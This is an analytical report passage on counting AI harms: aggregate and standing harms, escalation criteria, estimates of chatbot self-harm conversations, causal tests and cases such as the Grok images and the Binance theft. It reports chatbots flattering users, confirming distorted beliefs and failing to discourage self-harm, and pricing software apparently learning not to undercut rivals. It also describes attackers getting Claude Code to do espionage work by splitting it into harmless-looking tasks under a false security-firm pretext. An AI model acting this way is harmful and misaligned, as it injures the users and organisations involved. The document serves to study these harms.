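*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to directly measuring slight harm in ordinary use. It used AI classifiers to analyse 1.5 million conversations on Anthropic's consumer website for "disempowerment potential", the risk that a conversation would lead the user to hold distorted beliefs, make value judgements that were not their own, or act against their own values. For example, Claude sometimes confirmed a user's belief that others were persecuting them, or wrote complete personal messages that the user then appeared to send unchanged.

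Severe potential for distorted beliefs occurred in about one in 1,300 conversations, compared with about one in 2,100 for value judgements and one in 6,000 for actions. Mild potential occurred in roughly one in 50 to 70. Rates were higher in conversations about personal matters such as relationships.

Sharma and colleagues' figure of one in 1,300 conversations is 0.077%, which is very close to OpenAI's figure for psychosis and mania, but OpenAI counted users in a week rather than conversations. If a person had ten conversations a week, each with an independent one in 1,300 risk, the chance of at least one severe case that week would be nearly 0.8%. The risks are unlikely to be independent, since someone with a distorted belief may return to it repeatedly, so a few users could account for many of the cases.

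Sharma and colleagues also found that disempowerment potential became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. The evidence for this trend is weaker than the evidence for the overall rates because it comes from conversations that users chose to rate. The increase could reflect a change in the model, in who was using it, or in what they were willing to discuss. Users gave higher ratings to conversations with greater disempowerment potential, which suggests complaints and satisfaction scores would be a poor way to find this kind of harm.

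The study measured potential harm and usually could not show what happened to a user afterwards. A person might read a flattering answer and ignore it. But the study recorded mild cases as well as severe ones and covered a large sample of ordinary use, both of which would be difficult with an incident database built from news reports.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, raised the company's rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low" because of greater uncertainty after its models misbehaved in cyber tests. Anthropic has no similar rating that would change if disempowerment potential rose. In Sharma and colleagues' results, "severe" describes a single conversation and does not correspond to any threshold in the company's safety frameworks. The manipulation tiers come closest, but they concern a model's ability to run deceptive campaigns,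 so a chatbot that gradually distorted its users' beliefs by agreeing with them would not reach Tier 2, however many users it had.

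## What happens to small harms that add up?

Neither the EU's AI Act nor California's SB 53 has a rule for adding small harms together. In *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response*, Gomez, Ball and colleagues (2026) included one in their procedure for deciding which AI incidents need an international response. The rule let them treat millions of images, or a great many conversations, as one case, but it did not determine how severe that case was.

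### The eight criteria

The procedure is a flowchart. An assessor takes an incident through eight criteria and reaches one of three outcomes. "Escalate" calls for an international response, "alert" sends a warning or offers support, and "discard" means no international action. The criteria are:

1. whether an AI system was part of the causal chain, and how confident the assessor is about that;
2. whether the system is in scope;
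3. whether the incident should escalate at once, without proof of harm, because a model gave expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, a dangerous model's weights leaked, or a developer lost control of its system;
4. whether the incident belongs to a broader pattern;
5. whether it caused a recognised type of harm, and whether any one type reached level 4 (severe) or level 5 (catastrophic);
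6. whether the harm is spreading across borders in a way that calls for international coordination;
7. whether permanent harm in one country has consequences for others;
8. whether a near miss exposed a weakness that other systems may share.

An incident that isn't severe enough to escalate can still do so if its harm is widespread or permanent. A serious near miss leads only to an alert. Gomez and colleagues took their harm types and five-level scale from the MIT AI Incident Tracker's taxonomy.

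Under the fourth criterion, the assessor accounts for small harms that add up by looking for other incidents or near misses with the same root cause within a set period.

| Shared root cause | Example | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Technical | The same model or training dataset | About 30 days |
| Contextual | Similar companion chatbots from different companies | About 60 days |
| Capability | Different models that all flatter their users | About 90 days |

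The periods are longer for causes that span several companies, because separate reports take time to accumulate. If the assessor finds a match, they group the incidents into one cluster and grade its total harm.

### The ten incidents

Gomez and colleagues chose incidents that covered a range of risks and included some awkward cases. They also varied details such as the number of countries affected to see when the outcome changed.

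| Incident | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Cyber-espionage by a state-backed group using Claude Code | Escalate |
| Non-consensual sexualised images made with Grok | Escalate |
| Psychological harm from chatbot use | Escalate |
| Influence campaign by Russian military intelligence | Escalate |
| Pro-Kremlin disinformation planted for AI models to learn from | Escalate |
| Exposed database on a platform for AI agents | Alert |
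| AI agent's public attack on a software maintainer | Alert |
| Alleged ricin plot in India | Discard |
| Israeli military's reported use of AI to choose targets | Discard |
| OpenAI's alleged failure to warn police before a school shooting | Discard |

The assessors discarded the three cases for different reasons. Nobody had confirmed that AI played any part in the ricin plot. In the school shooting, AI was a possible way to detect the danger, not a cause of it. The military case would have had the highest severity of all, an estimated 5, but the assessors excluded it as military, even though the second criterion as written excludes no domains.

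The procedure worked best on incidents with a definite starting point and a traceable chain of events. It worked poorly on the sexualised images and the psychological harm, the two clearest cases of aggregate harm in the set.

### What grouping changed

In late December 2025, users of the social network X began asking its chatbot, Grok, to alter photographs of real women and children so they appeared undressed or in sexual poses. Gomez and colleagues put the peak at about 6,700 images an hour. Bloomberg Law's *Grok’s Sexualized Images Test the Limits of AI Oversight* (2026) also reports that people used Grok this way thousands of times an hour.

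Estimates of the total differ. *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) reported at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women. The OECD monitor's entry *Grok AI Generated Millions of Non-Consensual Sexualized Images, Including Minors* (2026) gives around 3 million images between 29 December and 9 January. Over those 12 days, that would average more than 10,000 an hour, well above the supposed peak of 6,700, so the OECD total and the hourly peak cannot be measures of the same thing. They probably rest on different definitions of a sexualised image.

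According to Gomez and colleagues, each image on its own might score 2 or 3 for severity, and a procedure that looked only at single images would not escalate any of them for severity. But the images came from the same model within a few weeks, so they share a technical root cause, and under the fourth criterion they count as one incident with millions of parts. The OECD monitor has no equivalent step, and the case appears there at least twice. A second entry, the OECD's *Grok AI Under Global Scrutiny for Generating Sexualized and Abusive Deepfake Content* (2026), covers the investigations in Brazil and California without giving the number of images.

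The psychological harm had to be grouped differently because it involved chatbots from several companies. The evidence was lawsuits over suicides, reports of people in hospital, and OpenAI's estimate of how many users show signs of a crisis. These cases share patterns in how the chatbots behave, such as reinforcing a user's delusions, and in how people use them. A regulator that looked at each conversation separately would have had nothing to escalate.

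This second kind of grouping is much harder in practice. A company can check whether its own model was involved in several incidents, but it can't see its competitors' records. Gomez and colleagues conclude that only a central body with data from many companies could reliably spot capability and contextual patterns, and no such body exists. Even pooled data would miss some patterns. The Russian influence campaign left no signal in any developer's systems; intelligence agencies, journalists and media auditors found it.

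Grouping cases also helps assessors establish causes. They usually can't tell from a single conversation whether the user would have become ill without the chatbot, but researchers can compare rates across many users. Suppose 12 in every 10,000 users of a chatbot developed delusions in a year, compared with 10 in every 10,000 similar people who did not use it. The chatbot would probably account for about two of the 12 cases, though nobody could say which two. Gomez and colleagues recommend such evidence as a supplement to assessing each case.

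### Did the total harm ever count as severe?

Gomez and colleagues give two incompatible accounts of why the Grok case escalated. In one passage, they say the severity criterion correctly caught the case once the assessors graded the images together. A later passage puts the combined severity at 4 to 5 and applies the same reasoning to harm from chatbots. Elsewhere, they report that neither case reached level 4 in any category, that both escalated because the harm crossed borders, and that the severity criterion is "essentially non-functional" for harms of this kind.

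The second account is more convincing because it fits the scale, where level 4 does not include distress or loss of dignity, however many people suffer them. Grouping adds up harm across incidents but not across categories, so a cluster with a 3 for privacy, a 3 for malicious content and a 3 for civil rights still has a top score of 3.

The scale also has no rule for how many small harms amount to a larger one. An assessor might rate a million level 2 images at level 4 to 5 combined, and most people would agree, but that score would be the assessor's own judgement.

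In a footnote, Gomez and colleagues do give a formula that would add small harms together:

*I* = (*C* × *N* × *D*) + *C*<sub>r</sub>

Here *I* is the overall damage, *C* is the basic cost to each person or organisation affected, *N* is the number affected, and *D* is the irreversible share of the harm, from 0 to 1. The last term, *C*<sub>r</sub>, is the cost of settling into a new normal. For the invented payment system that overcharged 400,000 customers by $50 each and refunded nobody, the part in brackets is 50 × 400,000 × 1, or $20 million. Refunding 90% of the money would have reduced it to $2 million.

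The formula works for money because $50 is a usable value for *C*, but there is no agreed value for the humiliation of finding a sexualised image of oneself online. Gomez and colleagues also offer the formula only as background. When an incident first comes in, the assessor uses only a worst-case estimate of *D*, so the number of people affected can be counted only through the severity scale, which failed.

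Both cases still had the right outcome, though the evidence was much stronger for Grok, which regulators in twelve jurisdictions had begun investigating. For psychological harm, OpenAI's figure was a worldwide total with no breakdown by country, and most documented cases came from the United States. The assessors inferred that the harm crossed borders because the chatbots are available almost everywhere.

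A national regulator that borrowed the severity scale could not rely on this second route. If all the victims of Grok's images had lived in one large country, the harm would have been just as great, but the case for escalation would have been weaker. That may be reasonable for a procedure about international responses, but a domestic reporting system needs a severity scale that works without the second route.

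The scale also makes no adjustment for who the victims are. According to the OECD's entry, about 23,000 of the 3 million images (under 1%) probably showed minors. AI Forensics' *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026) analyzed more than 20,000 images and found that 2% showed people who appeared to be 18 or younger. Gomez and colleagues cite nearly 10% for another set of images. The images of children received the same severity as those of adults, although the law treats them very differently. Gomez and colleagues want assessors to raise the severity when victims belong to a vulnerable group.

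Gomez and colleagues acknowledge that ten incidents cannot represent every type of AI risk, and that other assessors might have made some judgement calls differently. Even a single team gave the Grok case two different grades across the two accounts. They suggest repeating the exercise with groups of people from different organisations.

### Standing conditions

A standing condition is continuing low-level harm across a large population, with no clear start, end or single event. Psychological harm from chatbots is an example, because different users have harmful conversations at different times and no particular day marks the beginning of an incident.

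A trigger designed for events works badly for small harms that add up. Suppose chatbots contribute to 1,000 mental health crises a week. A rule that escalates at 500 a week would fire every week, and officials would soon stop paying attention. One that escalates at 5,000 would not fire even if the number of crises doubled. A rule that requires a distinct event would not fire however many crises there were.

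Any chatbot that is available worldwide and continues to harm some of its users will always meet the procedure's criterion on cross-border spread. Officials would then have to keep the case permanently escalated and learn nothing new from the escalation, or accept the harm as normal and risk missing any increase. Gomez and Machado, in *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?*, propose agreeing on a baseline for such harms and escalating when the rate rises too far above it. Without an agreed baseline, each developer in effect decides for itself how much harm is acceptable.

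They count non-consensual deepfakes as a standing harm too, but the Grok case began as a sudden surge. Tracking rates would have shown both the surge and its decline. AI Forensics' *AI-Generated Image Abuse* (2026) found that around half of the images Grok generated on X between 25 December and 1 January showed people in minimal clothing, and that the share had dropped below 10% by 13 and 14 January. The improvement was limited to X. People could still make far more explicit images on Grok's own website and app, so anyone monitoring only X would have concluded too early that the problem was over.

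### A question with a countable answer

Setting a baseline requires an estimate of how much harm there is. Mengesha and colleagues developed a method for estimating this from public information and tried it on conversations about self-harm. They borrowed from epidemiology, where researchers also have to work with incomplete reports about populations of uncertain size.

The method starts with a precisely worded question in four parts, which they call SORT: among these subjects, with this opportunity for harm, how many risk events happen in this timeframe? The self-harm question was:

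| Part | Self-harm question |
|---|---|
| Subject | Conversations between people in the United States and chatbots |
| Opportunity | The user seeks support about suicidal thoughts or self-harm |
| Risk event | The chatbot encourages suicidal thoughts or self-harm, or fails to discourage them |
| Timeframe | One calendar year |

The subject and opportunity define the exposure, meaning the number of conversations in which the harm could have happened, while the risk event defines the harm itself. Separating exposure from harm lets an analyst tell whether a chatbot has become more dangerous or is just being used more.

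Direct measurements are best. Where none exist, analysts combine partial sources, and if that fails, they ask experts for a plausible range. If the experts cannot agree, or their range spans more than a factor of 100, the analysts give no answer. Mengesha and colleagues found no direct measurement for self-harm conversations, so they combined sources.

They first searched the incident databases for a minimum number of cases. Besides the 2 and 12 records in the AI Incident Database, they found 8 matches for 2024 and 77 for 2025 in the OECD monitor. Many were duplicates or general articles about chatbots and mental health. Removing these left one individual case in 2024 and three in 2025.

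### How the estimate works

The estimate for all conversations has five steps:

1. ChatGPT had about 140 million weekly users in January 2024, 300 million in January 2025 and 850 million in December 2025. Mengesha and colleagues filled in the other months by assuming steady growth between these points.
2. About 18% of ChatGPT's users were in the United States.
3. ChatGPT's share of web traffic to the main chatbots fell from about 75% to about 60%. Dividing by this share gives the American users of all chatbots, about 34 million a week at the start of 2024 and 243 million by the end of 2025.
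4. In any week, 0.15% of users have a conversation that clearly indicates possible suicidal planning or intent, according to OpenAI. Over a year, that makes about 4 million conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025.
5. The chatbot responds badly in 60% of these conversations up to July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October. That makes about 2.4 million bad conversations in 2024 and 4 million in 2025.

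For one week in January 2024, the calculation is:

- 140 million × 0.18 ÷ 0.75 = about 34 million American users;
- 34 million × 0.0015 = about 50,000 conversations about suicide or self-harm;
- 50,000 × 0.6 = about 30,000 conversations in which the chatbot responded badly.

### Which assumptions matter most

The totals depend most on the percentages in the last step, which Mengesha and colleagues derived from OpenAI's test results. Like the tests in system cards, these tests were deliberately difficult, and OpenAI warns that the error rates are "not representative of average production traffic", meaning ordinary use. The true share of bad responses was probably well below 60%. If every percentage were a tenth as high, the totals would be 240,000 and 400,000 rather than 2.4 million and 4 million.

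OpenAI's standard for a bad answer also differs from the one in the question. An answer fails if it does not fully comply with the company's rules, so some failures may be much milder than encouraging self-harm. The clinicians who graded answers for OpenAI agreed with each other only 71% to 77% of the time. OpenAI published no results for models older than GPT-4o, so the 60% has to be used for those models too.

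The 0.15% figure has similar problems. OpenAI measured it in October 2025 and called it an initial analysis, but the estimate applies it to every week since January 2024. If people have become more willing to confide in chatbots, the figure is too high for 2024, and exposure has more than tripled. The calculation also counts only one conversation per user each week, though a distressed person may have several.

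Finally, the estimate assumes that all chatbots and their users resemble ChatGPT and its users. This is doubtful for companion chatbots such as Character.AI, which had 28 million monthly users in 2024 and 45 million in 2025. These chatbots are popular with teenagers and tend to agree with whatever a user says. Most of the well-known suicide cases involve teenagers, so an average across all users could hide the people at greatest risk.

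### More harm, but a lower rate

Dividing harm by exposure gives the share of risky conversations that went badly:

- 2024: 2.4 million ÷ 4 million = 0.60;
- 2025: 4 million ÷ 12 million = 0.33;
- change: 0.33 ÷ 0.60 = 0.56.

Harm grew by a factor of about 1.7 and exposure by a factor of 3, so the rate in 2025 was about 56% of the rate in 2024. Mengesha and colleagues reach nearly the same figure, but their paper inverts the division, printing 3 ÷ 1.7 = 0.55 instead of 1.7 ÷ 3. Three divided by 1.7 is about 1.8, which would mean the rate had risen.

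| Measure | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching records, AI Incident Database | 2 | 12 | × 6 |
| Matching records, OECD monitor | 8 | 77 | × 9.6 |
| Individual cases in the OECD monitor | 1 | 3 | × 3 |
| Estimated exposure (risky conversations) | 4 million | 12 million | × 3 |
| Estimated harm (conversations that went badly) | 2.4 million | 4 million | × 1.7 |
| Harm per exposure | 60% | 33% | × 0.56 |

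Each risky conversation had probably become safer, but someone who looked only at the matching records could conclude from their steep rise that chatbots had become far more dangerous. The databases' individual cases are also a tiny fraction of the total, even if the estimate of 4 million is ten times too high, so the same reader could wrongly conclude from the low counts that the problem affects only a handful of people.

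The rate can mislead too. Mengesha and colleagues label the trend "mitigating", meaning that exposure is growing while harm per exposure falls, but they caution that total harm can still be large and increasing. An engineer checking whether a safeguard works should look at the rate, but a health service planning for patients needs the total. The health service would also want to know how many people a chatbot had helped, which the estimate leaves out.

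To assess how certain the fall in the rate is, Mengesha and colleagues allowed for the harm figures being wrong by a factor of two and the exposure figures by a factor of 1.5. They then gave 58.6% of the weight to "mitigating", 31.6% to "unclassifiable" and 9.8% to "escalating", the category in which exposure and the rate are both rising. This calculation treats errors in harm and exposure as independent, but the harm estimate is the exposure estimate multiplied by the share of bad responses. An error in the number of users therefore affects both figures and largely cancels out when harm is divided by exposure.

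The rate therefore comes almost entirely from OpenAI's test results. The 33% for 2025 is an average of 60%, 20% and 8%, weighted by the number of conversations in each period. If the tests overstated every model's rate of bad responses in ordinary use equally, the fall to 0.56 would still be right, but the totals would be far too high. If OpenAI's models improved more on its tests than in real conversations, the fall would be exaggerated. OpenAI reports a similar improvement in ordinary use, with about 65% fewer bad responses after its updates, but that is also its own measurement.

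Yearly totals also don't show how the number of bad conversations changed during 2025. On the same assumptions, about 30,000 conversations a week went badly in January 2024, and the number climbed to roughly 140,000 by July 2025 as more people used chatbots. By December it was back to about 29,000, because the share of bad responses had dropped to 8%. The yearly total rose by two-thirds even though the weekly number ended almost where it had started. Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot detect a rise and reversal within a single period. Detecting when a standing condition is getting worse would require weekly or monthly figures.

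### Where the data are better, and where they are worse

Because American regulators require driverless car companies to report certain crashes, including fairly minor ones, Mengesha and colleagues could take the number of crashes from official records. It rose from 537 in 2024 to 1,021 in 2025. The estimated distance driven rose faster, from 57 million miles to 187 million, so the rate fell from about 9.4 crashes per million miles to 5.4.

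The distance driven is less certain than the number of crashes, because companies do not have to report it in the same way. Mengesha and colleagues estimated it by scaling up the mileage of Waymo, the largest operator, using the average of two estimates of its market share, 49% and 68%. The higher share alone would give roughly 140 million miles and about 7.5 crashes per million, and the lower would give roughly 230 million miles and 4.4 crashes per million. The crash rate falls in either case, so this conclusion is more robust than the one about chatbots, although a newspaper could still accurately report that crashes had nearly doubled.

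Wrongful arrests after mistaken facial recognition are at the other extreme. The AI Incident Database had six matching records for both 2022 and 2024, but the 2022 records represented six arrests and the 2024 records represented between 15 and 71. The American Civil Liberties Union, a campaign group, documented two cases in each year. Depending on the source, the harm stayed flat or grew as much as twelvefold.

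Exposure was also unclear, because the last survey of American cities dates from 2020, when 20% of them used facial recognition, and no one has a complete count of searches by state and local police. Extending the earlier trend suggests that use was still growing in 2024, but doesn't show how fast. Mengesha and colleagues declined to say whether each use of the technology had become more or less dangerous.

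## What happens to harms that AI sets off indirectly or makes possible?

Even with a full count of harms, someone has to decide which of them AI caused. The MIT AI Incident Tracker, for example, can give a secondary harm an indirect severity score only if someone has already connected that harm to the AI. European law covers harm that a system causes "directly or indirectly", but sets no limit on the number of steps between the system and the harm.

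### Three causal tests

An editor or regulator could use any of three tests:

- Under a direct-link test, harm counts only if it follows from the AI's output or action with no other decision or event in between. (Georgetown's test has a similar name but is looser.)
- Under a "but for" test, harm counts if it would not have happened but for the AI.
- Under a contributing-factor test, harm counts if the AI made it more likely or worse, even if it might have happened anyway.

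In an invented case, an AI credit-scoring system confuses Ana with a stranger who defaulted on a loan, and gives her a score of 480 instead of 710. She is the only applicant for a flat near her work, but the letting agent turns her down because it accepts nobody below 600. She moves in with her sister two hours away and starts arriving late to work. Her employer has to cut one of six jobs and picks hers, partly because of the lateness.

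| | Wrong score | Lost tenancy | Lost job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct link | Counts | Does not count, because the agent made a decision | Does not count |
| But for the AI | Counts | Counts, because she would have passed with 710 | Unclear, because the employer might have picked her anyway |
| Contributing factor | Counts | Counts | Counts |

The direct-link test is the easiest to apply, but a company can exploit it. The lost tenancy would be direct harm if the scoring system rejected applicants automatically, but not if an employee had to approve each rejection, even if the employee never disagreed with the system.

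The "but for" test can fail when each of several causes would have been enough to produce the harm by itself. Suppose two scoring companies had both confused Ana with the stranger, and the agent had checked both scores. Ana would still have lost the flat if only one score had been corrected, so on this test neither company caused the loss.

The contributing-factor test sets no limit on how far to trace harm. Without a job, Ana might miss her own loan payments, and her true credit score might fall to 480. The original error would have contributed to that too. Anyone who uses this test needs another rule for when to stop, such as counting only consequences that the company could have foreseen.

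### Harmless tasks in a harmful combination

In September 2025, Anthropic discovered that spies were using Claude Code, its coding tool, to try to break into about thirty organisations around the world, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies. A few of the attempts succeeded. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the operation, with high confidence, to a group sponsored by the Chinese state.

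People chose the targets, but Claude did an estimated 80 to 90% of the work. The attackers split the operation into small tasks that looked harmless on their own and told Claude it was working for a legitimate security firm.

Harm that arises only from a combination of tasks differs from aggregate harm. A regulator can multiply a $50 overcharge by 400,000 customers, but adding up the harm from a thousand individually harmless tasks gives zero. A reviewer can find the harm only by looking at what an account's requests achieve together.

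Nobody was well placed to see the whole chain of events. Anthropic could see the requests but not what the spies later did with the stolen data, and its announcement gives no estimate of the damage. The victims could investigate the damage but could not necessarily tell from a break-in which AI tool the intruder had used. Gomez and colleagues call this problem "detection asymmetry": the developer has the relevant data but cannot tell whether the harm has reached a threshold, while those who could assess the harm cannot see what triggered it. In this case Anthropic partly addressed the problem by notifying affected organisations.

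The break-ins come close to direct harm, because Claude carried out much of the intrusion. Any harm the spies later did with the data counts as enabling harm. The "but for" test is hard to apply to a single victim, since a state-backed group could have attacked any one of the targets without AI, but it is easier to apply to the whole campaign. Anthropic says a human team would have needed vast amounts of time to do the same work, so without AI the group would probably have attacked fewer organisations or taken much longer.

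Gomez and colleagues' procedure escalated the case immediately, under the criterion that doesn't require proof of harm. Of that criterion's three triggers, loss of developer control fits best, but only loosely, because Anthropic could still ban the attackers' accounts.

### Pricing algorithms that soften competition

Harm can also arise when AI systems interact, even if each one works properly. In 2017, AI pricing software became widely available to filling stations in Germany. It learns from past sales, costs and competitors' prices, then sets the price that should earn the station the most. Economists had warned that such programs might learn to keep prices high. If every program matches a price cut within minutes, no station gains much by cutting.

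Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, tested this on real prices from stations across the country. They had no list of the stations that used the software, so they had to infer it. Clark and Ershov (2023), in an article also called *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, explain how. The team looked for abrupt changes in four habits:

1. how many times a day a station changed its price;
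2. how quickly it responded to competitors;
3. how it reacted to changes in the price of crude oil;
4. how it reacted to local weather.

The team classed a station as an adopter if at least two of these habits changed within four weeks. About 20% of stations met this standard, most of them in the summer of 2017.

Adopters might have differed from other stations in ways that also affected profits, such as having better managers. To account for this, the team predicted each station's adoption from the share of its brand's stations that had adopted. A head office that subsidises the software makes adoption more likely at all of the brand's stations, however good each station's manager is.

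The team then measured margins, meaning the gap between the retail and wholesale price.

| Stations compared | Effect of adoption on margins |
|---|---|
| All adopters | Up about 15% |
| Adopters with no local competitor | No increase |
| Markets with two or three stations, where only some adopted | No increase |
| Markets with two or three stations, where all adopted | Up almost 40% |

Stations without competitors did not gain from the software, as they should have if it raised profits only by predicting demand better. This suggests that the software weakened competition. In markets where every station had adopted it, stations also became more likely to match a competitor's price cut immediately, but no more likely to follow a price rise. *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (2020), the draft version by Assad, Clark and colleagues, also reports that margins began to rise only about a year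 after every station in a market had adopted the software, which is consistent with the programs gradually learning not to undercut each other.

This is good evidence of an effect on margins but weaker evidence of its cause. The team inferred from stations' behaviour which ones had adopted the software, and does not know whether competing stations used the same program. Clark and Ershov say they know of no direct evidence that any company behaved anticompetitively. Most countries' competition laws allow companies to adopt such software independently, even if prices rise as a result.

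The loss to each driver is small. The 2020 draft estimated that margins in two-station markets rose by 2.2 cents per litre, or 28%, which implies a normal margin of about 8 cents. A 40% increase would then be roughly 3 cents per litre, or €1.50 on a 50-litre tank.

An incident database would miss this harm even if it accepted longer causal chains. The harm was already about as direct as possible, because drivers paid prices that the programs had set. In a two-station market, margins rose only if both stations adopted the programs, so each program also passes the "but for" test. But no single system failed, so no station or software company had an incident to report, and drivers could not see the lower price they would otherwise have paid. The harm became visible only when economists compared thousands of stations. Under the AI Incident Database's current rules, editors would probably file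 such a study as an issue rather than an incident.

### One system and one occurrence

*EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents* (Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz, January 2026) cites the fuel study in criticising the European Commission's draft guidance on reporting serious incidents. The paper argues that the draft assumes one AI system causes each incident in a single occurrence. It says the final version should recognise that unexpected behaviour can come from interaction between systems, and should cover cumulative harm from several occurrences. As a warning of how fast such harm can grow, it cites the 2010 "Flash Crash", when automated trading systems reacted to each other and nearly a trillion dollars in market value disappeared within minutes.

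They also argue that the espionage campaign would not clearly be reportable under the draft, since its effect came from many tasks rather than one event. That is debatable, because a regulator could treat the whole campaign as one incident.

Better wording about interactions would probably not have made either example reportable, because the guidance concerns Article 73, which covers only high-risk AI systems. Neither a coding tool nor fuel-pricing software would normally count as high-risk.

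The criticism is stronger for systems that the Act does cover. Suppose two lenders use AI credit-scoring systems, and each system treats a refusal by the other lender as a sign of risk. If one lender turned down an applicant over a trivial error, the other could soon refuse them too, and the first lender's system would then count that refusal as further evidence of risk. Both providers could truthfully say that their systems had worked as designed, and neither could see the whole loop from its own data.

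It is also unclear who should report such a case. The regulator may receive two reports of the same harm if both providers must report it, or none if each can leave it to the other. Fernández Ashman and colleagues ask the Commission to let users, researchers, civil society groups and whistleblowers report incidents too. This is probably their most useful proposal, since outside researchers found the effect in the fuel market.

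### The Binance theft

On 29 October 2026, thieves stole about $6.3 billion from Binance, a cryptocurrency exchange. The FBI blames a North Korean group, which North Korea denies. Constantin (2026), in *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack*, sets out the company's account of the attack:

1. In June, an engineer who worked on Binance's wallets downloaded a tampered developer tool. Binance replaced his computer, but the attackers had already learned what he did and who his colleagues were.
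2. In September, someone posing as a project director at a company that did not exist contacted another engineer about a job. After several interviews, the engineer downloaded a coding test that contained malware.
3. On 20 October, the attackers used the compromised computer, together with one of Binance's internal AI tools, to gain control of the systems of two wallet developers.
4. Nine days later, they used stolen credentials to empty the wallets.

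AI also appears in the first step, but only as bait. Landymore (2026), in *It Turns Out Binance's $6 Billion Hack Happened Because Its Employees Were Vibe Coding*, reports that the engineer was trying to install an AI coding tool when he clicked a malicious advertisement. No AI system had done anything at that point. The theft arguably would not have happened without his interest in AI, but he could have picked up the same malware while looking for a spreadsheet program.

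The internal AI tool in the third step is a better reason to call this an AI incident, but its importance is disputed. Ori Segal, who runs the security company Cybore, told The Jerusalem Post that the tool was the only new element (*Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*). The other steps used fake recruiters, malicious files, reused credentials and excessive permissions, and "none of it required a model", Segal said. Binance's founder, Changpeng Zhao, sees a larger role for AI. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Binance's $6.3 Billion Hack* (2026) quotes Zhao as saying after the theft that "AI is just making hacking so much easier now." *Crypto industry hit by three or four hacks a day* (Ingham, 2026) reports that Zhao repeated the point at the Oxford Union and added that the industry suffers three or four hacks a day.

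Both have an interest in the explanation they give. Binance looks better if the theft resulted from a general advance in hacking than if it resulted from Binance's own overly broad permissions, and Segal's company sells a system that detects suspicious activity in video calls. Segal's claim is more specific, and it matches Binance's account of the attack. Zhao may be right about hacking in general, but that does not show what AI contributed to this theft.

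The theft fails the direct-link test because the AI tool did not take the money. The "but for" test has no clear answer, since the attackers already controlled one engineer's computer and might have reached the other computers another way. The AI tool was a contributing factor, so the case belongs in an incident database. Leaving it out would lose a rare example of thieves using a company's own AI against it.

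The severity is harder to judge. The gross loss is over six times California's $1 billion threshold, though SB 53 probably would not apply because people directed the theft. By 3 November, about $2.85 billion had been frozen or intercepted, leaving some $3.45 billion missing. EconoTimes' *Binance Traces $6.34 Billion Theft to Months-Long Intrusion Campaign* (2026) reports that 98% of the affected assets were back in place by 31 October. Binance had promised to cover all losses, so the thieves did not necessarily return those assets, and the loss mostly moved from customers to the company.

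A grade of 5 would suit the theft as a whole but would be misleading as a grade for harm caused by AI. In a total of AI-related losses for 2026, this one record would outweigh 300 cases like the payment system that overcharged customers by $20 million, where the AI caused the entire loss. The record should therefore give the full loss, state that the AI tool contributed, and leave the AI's share blank until there is evidence for a figure.

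In its first notice, *Security Incident Update*, published on 30 October, Binance blamed the theft on a compromised laptop. The AI tool's role became public only on 3 November, five days after the theft. The OECD monitor gathers articles for four days, so it could have finished grading the event before anyone outside the investigation knew that AI was involved.

### The case for stopping early

These cases also show why an editor might prefer a short causal chain. Attribution gets less certain with every step, so a database full of claims based on long chains would be a poor guide to what AI does. If investigators are 90% sure that the wrong score cost Ana the flat, and 50% sure that losing the flat cost her the job, they can be only 45% sure that the score cost her the job. One more uncertain step could easily bring this below 25%.

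Long chains also lead to double counting. Suppose Ana loses $9,000 in wages before she finds new work. The scoring company's record might include this loss as a consequence of the wrong score. If the letting agent used an AI tool to screen tenants and the employer used another to choose whom to dismiss, their records might include it too. Adding up the three records would then give $27,000 in losses and perhaps three victims. The editor of a single database could avoid this by entering the loss once and linking it to all three systems, but this is much harder when the three companies report to different regulators and none of them names Ana.

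Spies chose to attack the thirty organisations, and thieves chose to rob Binance, so a developer may reasonably object to a public record that lists these crimes among the harms of its product. Anthropic itself disclosed the espionage campaign, but other companies might keep quiet if disclosure led to a severe entry in a database.

A partial reply is that a record of causes need not assign fault. Gomez and colleagues left intent out of their criteria because officials can seldom establish it when an incident is first reported. They point to international health rules, which require countries to report certain outbreaks whether natural or deliberate. The comparison works for an official who has to respond quickly, but it is less reassuring for a developer, because a victim's lawyer could still quote the record in court.

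### Labels for uncertain causes

Incident databases can answer the objection about weak attribution by recording how certain each causal claim is. The Goals, Methods, and Failures taxonomy, hosted by the AI Incident Database, already does this for technical causes. According to Paeth and colleagues, its annotators mark each cause as "known" or "potential", save the news passage they relied on, and write down their reasoning. Other editors can change the label when new evidence appears. By 2024, annotators had applied the taxonomy to 188 incidents. Because it is designed for technical failures, it does not suit deepfakes or other harms from AI that works as intended.

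The same labels could apply to each step in a chain of harm:

| Case | Known | Potential |
|---|---|---|
| Ana's credit score | The wrong score cost her the flat | Losing the flat cost her the job |
| Espionage campaign | Claude did most of the work | The spies used the stolen data to do further harm |
| German fuel prices | Margins rose where all local stations appeared to adopt the software | The programs learned not to undercut each other |
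| Binance theft | The attackers used an internal AI tool | The theft would have failed without it |

With labels like these, an editor could include Ana's job without blaming the AI for it. A cautious analyst could count only the known steps, while someone looking for early signs of a new problem could also count the potential ones.

Two labels are still crude, since "potential" covers both a claim that is 45% likely and one that is 5% likely. Percentages would be more useful for large numbers of similar cases. If 1,000 people lost their jobs as Ana did, each with a 45% chance that a wrong score was the cause, wrong scores would have caused about 450 of the losses. But this total would be only as accurate as the 45% estimate, which would often be a guess.

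Confidence that AI was involved in a harm is also different from how much AI contributed to it. Binance itself reported that the attackers used its AI tool, so an editor could mark the tool's involvement as known. An analyst who selected only known cases would include the entire $6.3 billion loss, unless the record had a separate label for how much of it was due to AI.

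## What does data breach disclosure teach?

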